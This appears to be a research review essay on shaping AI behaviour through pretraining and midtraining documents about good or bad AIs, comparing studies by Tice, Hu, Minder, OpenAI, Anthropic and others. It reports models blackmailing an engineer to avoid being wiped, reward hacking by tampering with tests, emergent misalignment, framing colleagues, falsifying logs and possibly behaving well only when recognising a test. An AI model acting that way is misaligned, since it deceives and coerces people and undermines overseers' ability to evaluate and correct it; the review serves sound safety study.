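All the models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the good-AI model chose badly 9% of the time and the baseline 34%. Depending on the prompt, about 60% to 80% of the original gap on the matched questions remained, much more than in most of the fine-tuning experiments on gender bias.

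Post-training didn't improve the good-AI model, whose rate without a system prompt rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, and the test, which is about deception and seeking power. The mismatch probably also helped preserve the gap between the good-AI model and the baseline, since post-training taught the baseline little about such dilemmas. RoBERTa's bias against "gay" probably lasted for a similar reason.

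Better training can also lead models to choose bad actions at low rates without these documents. Tice and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size with better scores on general benchmarks. With the same prompt, these models chose the bad action in 8% and 13% of cases on the matched questions. A developer whose models already have such low rates might gain less from adding documents.

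Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. Developers could therefore try different documents on an existing model without repeating its pretraining. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens, so the 500 million for a late addition would cost around $250. Training one of their models from start to finish cost about $35,000.

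Models trained with the documents did score lower on tests of general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Some of the drops were larger. With documents throughout, accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell from 66% to 55%, and with late documents, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 53% to 47%. With only one training run of each kind, it is impossible to tell how much of this is chance.

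### Ordinary retraining and harmful retraining

The improvement lasted through further training on unrelated material. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and every model stayed close to its rate at the end of post-training. This is encouraging because developers and their customers often retrain models for particular tasks. However, this material contains few AIs that behave badly, so retraining on ordinary web text would be a harder test.

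Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, on risky financial advice and on recommendations of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned, like the models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The pretraining documents did not protect against it, since none of the four models consistently resisted better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the good-AI model recommended absolute censorship when asked about ruling the world.

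This is a little surprising on the persona account of Marks and colleagues. If pretraining had made a good assistant much more probable, overturning that should take more evidence of bad character. Perhaps thousands of harmful answers would outweigh any realistic starting point. A test with only a few harmful examples might have revealed a difference.

### What the test could have missed

The biggest weakness is that the training documents came from the test questions. The gender studies that used one word list both to swap words and to measure bias had a similar problem. The held-out questions only partly solve it, because they share so much with the matched ones.

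The test also measures only a choice between two written options in a single reply. A model that picks "report the vulnerability" might still exploit one when it has real tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for tests of that kind.

They trained only one model of each type. The error margins they report, mostly one or two percentage points, reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is too large to be an accident of one run, particularly as the late additions gave similar results. Smaller differences, such as the one between 9% and 14% after post-training, could be accidents of one run.

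Finally, their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers now devote a lot of computing power to. OpenAI has since reused the data in tests on its own models.

### Stories did worse than dense documents

Tice and colleagues also tried training on the Hyperstition project's fiction. One model's midtraining included 5,219 retold novels. Another's included 28,872 short stories about the angelic beings, and its prompt cast it as one of them. Both did much worse on the test than a model trained on the synthetic documents.

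The second model made bad choices less often than the baseline, but the stories can't be credited with all of the improvement. Tice and colleagues had also filtered out most of the other text about AI for this experiment, and filtering by itself lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%.

There are at least three possible reasons why the fiction failed. The stories rarely deal with the dilemmas in the test. They are mostly plot and scenery, whereas the synthetic documents are mostly about what an AI does and why. And a model this small may be unable to infer what an AI should do about its own shutdown from a story in which an AI is kind to Huckleberry Finn. Tice and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, with stories written from the same source material as the documents. Until somebody makes that comparison, the result is stronger evidence about these particular stories than about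 fiction in general.

### How text about bad AIs might help

Oddly, the table shows that the model given bad-AI documents throughout training chose badly less often after post-training (21%) than the baseline did (34%). *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found something similar with toxic language, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the same process may be at work.

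Li and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' continuations were on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting a model's representations away from toxicity as it generates text.

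| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan posts started out more toxic than the model trained without them, but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The benefit was largest with around 10% 4chan posts. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained with 4chan posts, but weak steering did little damage.

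Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores features. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that another feature has almost the same direction. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. Clean text contains little toxicity, so a model trained on it may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, and suppressing one then damages the other. With enough toxic text, toxicity gets a more separate direction and is easier to suppress. Consistent with this, probes detected toxicity slightly but significantly better in the model trained on 4chan posts.

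A model trained on many accounts of AI misconduct might likewise represent misconduct more distinctly, which would give post-training a clearer target. This guess is reasonable but explains only some of the results, since the models that got bad-AI documents late ended up at 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline. Perhaps a distinct representation needs more text or an earlier start, as Li and colleagues mixed in their toxic posts from the beginning. But nobody has measured how entangled misconduct is in Tice and colleagues' models.

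There are two other problems. The post-training data contained little about deception and seeking power, so it isn't clear what would have suppressed them. And the bad-AI model's rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad-AI documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no explanation for this. The odd result could be an accident of a single training run, and it would be rash to add stories about evil AIs to a training set because of it.

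### Filtering compared with adding

Filtering out text about AI helped, but much less than adding good examples. It did little for a model already trained on the good-AI documents. Filtering lowered that model's rate on the matched questions from 9% to 4% before post-training, and from 9% to 7% after it. Tice and colleagues think the gain is too small to justify filtering a whole corpus and losing useful text.

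One reason may be that a filtered model has hardly any information about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. On the personality questionnaire, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the baseline's, as if it had learned no clear picture of what an AI is like. A model may have to recognise a kind of misconduct to avoid it. The findings on toxicity suggest this, as does the Llama model that paired "black" with "guilty" because it didn't represent the words as being about race.

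Filtering is still useful. Text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for instance, could help the model evade them, and adding good examples wouldn't remove that knowledge. Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples and filtering out only the most harmful text.

### Claims that Claude does or doesn't cheat

The documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment mostly show an AI making a choice, while those in Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* only make claims about how an AI behaves. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the tests for a program. This early Anthropic experiment, published in January 2025, used two sets of documents, neither of which contained examples of reward hacking. One set described a world in which Claude always reward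 hacks when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does.

The effects were moderate. The largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks without the documents, 9.1% after training on those that said Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on those that said it doesn't. For a version of Claude Haiku, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two of the smaller models didn't fit the pattern, and in one case the researchers don't know why.

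The documents against cheating also had a side effect. In the largest model, the share of answers that included reasoning about how to get the most reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. Hu and colleagues trace this to a claim in some of the documents that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward. The model apparently learned the focus on reward along with the advice against cheating. Stories about why an AI behaves well could likewise teach a model an unwanted motive.

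Post-training largely undid the harm from the pro-cheating documents. Models trained on the anti-cheating documents still cheated less after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, but not after training on example conversations. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning uses answers the model produces itself, and so retains more of its habits, whereas example conversations come from outside. They applied the two kinds of training separately, and expect that doing both would leave less of the effect.

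The documents could also have a bad effect that stayed hidden until later training. In a further experiment, training on example conversations first reduced reasoning about reward to a low level in all the models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded cheating. Every model learned to cheat more, but the one trained on the pro-cheating documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

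This is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice test, because the models carried out tasks. But the training sets were very large, with 92 million tokens against cheating and 150 million for it, all used at the end of pretraining. Models trained on either set also became somewhat less capable.

### Documents or question-and-answer pairs

A developer could skip the documents and train a model on good answers instead. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared the two methods, using compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it. The documents look like institutional reports and present concern for animals as a normal part of competent work and of being a helpful AI. The answers were compassionate replies to questions about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 examples of one or the other, then tested it on 26 new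 questions about animal welfare.

The model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on answers 40%. The lead then shrank as the researchers trained both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial comparison was lopsided because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens to learn from, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. The scoring may also have favoured the documents, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote them and judged the answers. In another test, documents by Gemini led to a score of 47%, compared with 37% and 38% for documents by two other models. Gemini may write better documents, or it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing.

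The documents never mentioned people, but they also made the model more compassionate towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density. This difference did persist after ordinary fine-tuning. Documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised it without mentioning AI, which supports the idea that a model learns about itself from text about AIs.

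The loss of the lead after 5,000 examples seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found effects that survived millions of example conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they compared the documents with and without AI in a model that hadn't had such training, and ordinary example conversations still greatly reduced its compassion.

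The amount of text is a more likely reason, because even the late additions in Tice and colleagues' experiment used about 100 times as many tokens. The kind of later training also seems to matter. Reinforcement learning did not reduce compassion the way example conversations did, which fits what Hu and colleagues found.

### Reflections in the first person

Minder and colleagues inserted comments in the assistant's voice into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus of 500 billion tokens. Each of these documents received one comment at a random point. In the comment, a character responds to the preceding text in light of a written constitution. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

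The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on the comments from the start of pretraining, another only in midtraining, and others not at all. Post-training used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant has the same voice and values as the character in the comments.

The model with early comments chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model without any comments on moral dilemmas not covered in training. Late comments made no difference on these dilemmas, and neither did filtering out harmful documents. The model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while all the models without early comments put learning and creativity first. Late comments were enough only for resisting jailbreaks.

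Tice and colleagues had found that late documents work about as well as early ones. The difference may come from how close the training text was to the test. Their documents described the kinds of dilemma in the questions, which a model can probably learn quickly at any stage. The comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to work out what the values mean for an AI in a dilemma. Size could also matter, since early comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points in models with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text.

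The benefit also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same requests instead of answers in the character's voice, the early comments no longer gave a clear advantage on the dilemmas. They call the connection between the character and the assistant persona "binding". A developer who adds good characters in pretraining and then uses standard post-training may therefore gain little. With matching post-training, the assistant used some of what the model had learned only in pretraining. Even after the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article about a fifth as often as it otherwise would have.

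To test how long the values last, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models then made worse choices, but those with early comments still did better than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, and the success rate of one kind of attack rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in just 3,000 of the earlier safety examples prevented most of the damage.

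In the smaller models, comments in the third person had almost no effect on how well the model followed the constitution. This matters for anyone who writes stories about AIs, because most stories are in the third person. But it is only a hint, since it comes from a single run at a size where many of the effects were weak. Minder and colleagues also measured choices by the probabilities of two options, and did no reinforcement learning.

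### Documents that changed opinions but made conduct worse

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) focused on reinforcement learning, where earlier work had found that learning to cheat on coding tasks can also cause emergent misalignment. Telling the model during this training that cheating is acceptable prevents the wider misalignment, just as asking for insecure code does. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could convey the same message before the reinforcement learning began.

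Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that describe cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Judging by its answers, the model accepted this claim. It spoke well of cheating, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating.

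The documents increased misalignment in models that learned to cheat. The researchers measured misalignment with simulated conversations and with scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Across several runs, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them. Saying in the prompt that cheating was acceptable kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat.

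Jose and Stastny also wrote documents that connect cheating with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat did take on those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Their documents may even have strengthened that link by mentioning the two together so often.

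Jose and Stastny's study doesn't rule out success during pretraining, when the old association is still forming. They used about 200 million tokens on a model that had already finished its training, while Tice and colleagues used billions from the start. But the model Tice and colleagues trained on documents about good AIs was no better at resisting emergent misalignment, so pretraining hasn't solved this problem yet either.

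### Text about the people who use AI

A model's behavior can also change because of what it learns about its users. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, October 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of documents that differ only in why people use AI. In one set, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. Each document has a counterpart in every other set with the same task, setting and genre, so the matching is almost as strict as in gender swapping.

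The model that had learned to expect exploitation inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a game where it could send money to a partner that could return some, it sent 8 cents to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. So it mainly distrusted people. The models' statements about users shifted even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text.

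Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on the kind of text about misaligned AIs that Tice and colleagues used, and its beliefs and behaviour changed in a different way. A developer who corrected only the text about AIs would therefore miss this influence. News reports of fraud and hacking with chatbots accurately describe what some users do, and they will be in the training text of future models.

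## Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic on their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested documents about well-behaved AIs on their own models, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such documents improved a model's answers to dilemmas like those in the documents but had little other effect. Two months later, Anthropic reported that documents and stories unrelated to blackmail cut a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Both companies used reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not, and both had their models carry out simulated tasks as well as answer questions.

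### OpenAI's three models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers made three versions of it. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of text about bad AIs. The third was trained on neither.

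All three then learned to reason, from worked examples and from reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The three versions did about equally well on hard science questions and programming problems, so the documents caused no visible loss of ability, unlike in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

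| Kind of test | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Chooses between a good and a bad action in Tice and colleagues' dilemmas | Good-AI documents did best and bad-AI documents worst |
| Chat (seven tests) | Replies to a message, for instance one that reliably leads models to deceive the user | Good-AI and bad-AI documents did about equally well on five tests, and neither did worse than no documents on any |
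| Agent (two sets of tests) | Carries out a task in which it could secretly break a rule, or can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

The effect was weaker on tests that were less like the documents. Even among the multiple-choice questions, it was smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. This fits the prediction from the debiasing record that conduct would improve most on tests that resemble the training text. The effect was also smaller overall than Tice and colleagues had found, perhaps because all three versions already chose well much more often than their models did.

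The bad-AI documents help test whether a model learns from stories how an AI like itself behaves. If it does, good examples should have a better effect than bad ones. On five of the chat tests, the kind of document made no clear difference. On a sixth, about showing concern for people's long-term wellbeing in fields such as health and law, the model trained on the bad-AI documents did better. The model trained on the good-AI documents did better only on the seventh, in which a model can blackmail a person to avoid being replaced.

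The agent tests were just as inconsistent. The good-AI model behaved best on tests about colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, but worst on one about checking long documents. Each version was trained only once, so some of these reversals could be due to chance.

### Why good and bad examples might have the same effect

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for the cases where bad examples did better. Their main guess is that both kinds of document make misconduct by AIs more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. They cite Li and colleagues, who found that models trained on some toxic text became easier to make polite. The scores give this guess some support. Conduct improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, although nothing in that training was about safety. Outside the multiple-choice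 questions, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of documents.

The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests. Many of them describe AI safety research, including staged situations in which an AI has a chance to misbehave. A model trained on thousands of these documents may notice when it is in such a situation and behave well for that reason, whether the AIs in the documents were good or bad. OpenAI's researchers didn't measure this, but they list it for later studies to check. It would fit with the results on the blackmail and wellbeing tests, which both use invented situations and where both sets of documents gave their largest gains over no documents. It doesn't explain why other tests with invented situations showed so little improvement.

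They also suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of document might work better, or that the documents should come earlier in training. The evidence on timing is mixed. Text added late in training worked nearly as well as text added early for Tice and colleagues, but not for Minder and colleagues.

### Anthropic's stories

Anthropic began with a failure of its own models in a staged test from 2025. In the test, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of a longer research post.

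The longer post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the misconduct mostly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. A model suddenly given control of an email account was in unfamiliar territory and, the researchers believe, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Another is that a smaller version of Anthropic's post-training hardly lowered the rate of misconduct and soon stopped lowering it at all. The AI Futures Project had argued that misbehaviour usually comes from what post-training rewards, but here it seems to have come from something post-training left out.

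If that is right, better stories should help. The researchers gave a copy of Claude's constitution to a model that had only been pretrained and had it write fiction about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the document. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on a general set of conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. The stories clearly reduced misconduct in three honeypot tests, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime, even though none of the stories was written to resemble these situations.

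Kutasov and colleagues then wrote about 12,000 more stories (30 million tokens), many of them about an AI in ordinary but difficult conversations. The AI in them has what the researchers call good mental health, in that it sets boundaries, doesn't berate itself and keeps calm, and the narration describes what it thinks and feels. When they added these stories to documents about the constitution, misconduct fell to between a third and three quarters of its level with the documents alone. The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% came from using a large set of documents that emphasized such stories.

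This looks very different from the result for the Hyperstition project's fiction, which did badly in Tice and colleagues' test. This may be because Anthropic's stories explain why the AI acts as it does, and because Anthropic's models are far more capable. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of their stories matters. They think the focus on mental health helps, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

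### Documents about the constitution

The other part of the training text was about the constitution itself. Some documents imitated blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and others discussed the constitution as a student might discuss their country's own. These two types worked best. The researchers also tried documents describing Claude, or AIs in general, as following the constitution, and documents claiming that an AI that follows one part of it follows the rest. The Hyperstition project had come to favour dense statements that an AI is good, so the two projects disagree about what to write, though they used different models and tests.

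Kutasov and colleagues also turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models learned facts about the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models have already learned to take facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may instead teach them that the assistant makes things up.

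A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. To check for this, the researchers compared many experimental models and found that those that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less often. This shows that the models weren't just memorising. It doesn't prove that knowing the text caused the better conduct, because models trained on more documents would improve on all three measures anyway.

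More text helped throughout the range tested. In one series of models, a mixture of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The 19% figure comes from a set with more emphasis on stories.

### Practising for the test

Before settling on documents, Anthropic's researchers tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could pursue a strong goal unethically, and the researchers kept answers in which the AI resisted. They also wrote a set in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct on the three honeypot tests after training on each set.

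| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good conduct and better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Training on some 10,000 examples of an AI turning down almost exactly the same temptation had surprisingly little effect. To get better reasoning, the researchers made a second set of examples. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI behaved the same way in both sets, but it weighed its values more often in the second, while in the first it often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

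This is the closest anyone has come to testing Askell and colleagues' belief that a model learns more from rules that come with reasons. The result supports their belief, though the extra instructions probably improved the answers in other ways too. The researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives in its reply.

In one of the advice examples, a security engineer at an electricity network asks how far automated defences should be able to go without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to name a threshold because the decision belongs with the people who run the network. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution to refer to. Without that rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the quality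 of the answers rather than from the subject of the conversations alone.

The researchers then ran a broader automated audit of the models' conduct. Anthropic reports that training on near-copies of the test did not improve the audit results. The advice set, with at most a tenth as many tokens, produced the best model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, shows the same problem. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples.

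A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the near-copies had worked. Tests made of swapped pairs similarly made gender swapping look more effective than it was. The advice set shows that a narrow result isn't inevitable, but the comparison doesn't settle why it did better, because its situations were further from the test and its answers, unlike those in the near-copies, had also been rewritten against the constitution. An obvious next step would be to rewrite the near-copies' answers in the same way.

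### Reinforcement learning that pulls the same way

To test whether the benefit of the documents lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One trained only on general examples, and another trained on the constitution documents first. The other two combined the documents with carefully written conversations, about harmlessness in one case and the model's values in the other. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead on the honeypot tests, on questions about the constitution and on the audit. They led in admirable conduct as well as in avoiding bad conduct.

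The researchers had chosen tasks that reward harmlessness, so the later training pushed all the models in the same direction as the documents. This makes the result weak evidence against the prediction that later training would outweigh the stories. In the debiasing studies where a correction wore off, the later data contradicted it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Jose and Stastny's documents, which were meant to limit the damage from such cheating, increased it.

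Conduct on the honeypot tests also improved slightly faster when the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use for those tasks. This fits their view that the original problem was a gap in what the training covered.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but this is weak evidence that the stories helped. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on near-copies of the test and changed many other parts of its safety training at about the same time. Later models' training data may also include discussion of the test, which Anthropic made public in 2025. The researchers avoided this last problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining had ended before then.

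### Comparing the two experiments

The two companies' experiments differ in almost every respect, which makes it hard to say why one worked so much better.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Invented AIs facing dilemmas like those in the multiple-choice test | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that live up to it |
| Reasons for good conduct | Included | Included, often with the AI's thoughts and feelings |
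| Amount | 340 million tokens | 14 million to about 350 million tokens |
| Compared with | Bad-AI documents, and no documents | Mainly no documents |
| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety training | General conversations, and in one experiment reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Tests | Multiple choice, seven chat tests and two sets of agent tests | Three honeypot tests, questions about the constitution and a broad audit |
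| Who ran it | OpenAI, testing a method from outside researchers | Anthropic, testing a method it uses on its products |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic got a benefit from 14 million tokens, about 4% of what OpenAI used, and its larger sets were about the same size as OpenAI's. Including reasons can't be the whole explanation either, since Tice and colleagues' documents also describe why the AI rejected the bad action. Anthropic's stories may well give better reasons, or reasons that apply to more situations, but nobody has compared the reasons in the stories with those in Tice and colleagues' documents.

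The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and their results on it agree. It was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good-AI documents clearly did best. If OpenAI had run only honeypot tests like Anthropic's, its report might have been much more positive. The results still differ on broader conduct, because the constitution documents improved the results of Anthropic's audit, while the good-AI documents had no consistent effect on OpenAI's wider range of tests.

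OpenAI's experiment also included documents about bad AIs, a control that Anthropic's lacked. On the blackmail test, even these documents led to better conduct than no documents. Some of Anthropic's improvement might likewise come from training on a lot of text about AI ethics, regardless of how the AIs in it behave. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because some types of document worked better than others. Anthropic could test how much the content matters by training a model on documents about AIs that violate the constitution, although it might reasonably hesitate to do this with a capable model.

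Later training is perhaps the most plausible explanation. After the documents, OpenAI's model was trained to solve problems, with no further training on its character. Nothing in that later training indicated that the assistant resembled the invented AIs in the documents. Anthropic's documents were largely about Claude, and Anthropic followed them with conversations from the data it uses to train Claude. Minder and colleagues' early comments also gave a clear advantage on dilemmas only when the post-training matched them.

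No experiment has isolated any of these differences. Researchers could do so by training copies of a single model on each company's documents, putting copies of each resulting model through each company's later training, and running both sets of tests on the four final models. The companies also had different stakes in the results. Anthropic has built its approach to training around a constitution and has an interest in showing that it works. OpenAI had less at stake because others had devised the method, and its researchers say they are still enthusiastic about other versions of it.

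### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), who are outside the two companies, directly tested how much later training matters. They used open models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that divides work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost. Another describes clerks who pick the cheapest crew.

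After midtraining the models on one set of documents or the other and giving them some general instruction training, the researchers trained them on 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples did not reveal the clerk's motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter and the lowest price conflict. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that go against the documents.

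| Documents | Choices that fit the documents, after neutral examples | After 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Clerks who pick the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

Documents can determine which motive a model learns from examples that fit either one. This is encouraging for people who write stories about AIs, but 164 examples were enough to undo the effect of 190 million tokens.

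The persona account of Marks and colleagues makes this less surprising than it sounds. If each example $e_i$ is evidence about the clerk's motive, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{charter} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{price} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{charter})}{P(\text{price})} \prod_i \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{charter})}{P(e_i \mid \text{price})}.$$

The documents set the first ratio on the right. An example that fits both motives equally well multiplies that ratio by one, so 98% of the examples change nothing, however many there are, and only the contrary 2% are evidence of what the clerk wanted. If a contrary example were only twice as likely from a clerk who cares about price as from one who follows the charter, ten of them would cut the odds that the clerk follows the charter by a factor of 1,024.

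A developer's post-training data could easily contain a few such examples, such as coding tasks with faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. The model's opinions might not reveal the problem. After training on the contrary examples, the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, but it usually chose the cheaper crew. This is what the debiasing record predicts, that training changes what a model says more than what it does.

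Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without contrary examples. Baines and colleagues tested this on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. After ordinary training on neutral examples, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning on neutral tasks, without written reasoning, the difference from a control model was only 8%, and all the models leaned towards the cheaper crew. Reinforcement learning reduced the benefit only slightly in a version that reasoned before answering, although that version sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

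The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the examples left out. In one experiment, the examples all followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never applied in them. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed those two clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with general descriptions of clerks who obey them.

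The result was worse with an invented version of the programming language Python. Training on examples that used some of its rules made models less likely to follow the rules described only in documents. Developers want stories to prepare a model for situations they can't demonstrate, but the documents had the least effect in those situations.

Assigning ships' crews has little to do with ethics, and most of the results come from a single training run. The models also had much less post-training than a commercial one, and Baines and colleagues expect that companies have better methods. Their experiments still help explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict. Documents seem to work well when later training supports them or doesn't address the same behaviour, and badly when it pushes the model toward different behaviour. OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because maths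 and programming tasks don't obviously favour bad conduct. But the weakening under neutral reinforcement learning suggests that later training may not have to favour bad conduct to reduce the documents' effect.

### Later reports from the companies

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind point to a different source of blackmail in one of their own models. After pretraining, this version of Gemini had learned only from example answers written by another AI model, the teacher, without reinforcement learning. Its tendencies to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario and to get confused about dates both seem to have come largely from the teacher.

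Engels and Nanda found small groups of prompts for which having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. They still can't say which features of the remaining text carry the traits. Removing gender words from biographies had much the same weakness, and Tice and colleagues also gained more by adding text than by filtering it. Engels and Nanda's result also complicates Anthropic's diagnosis, because blackmail may come from old fiction in one company's models and from a teacher's answers in another's. Better stories would address only the first cause.

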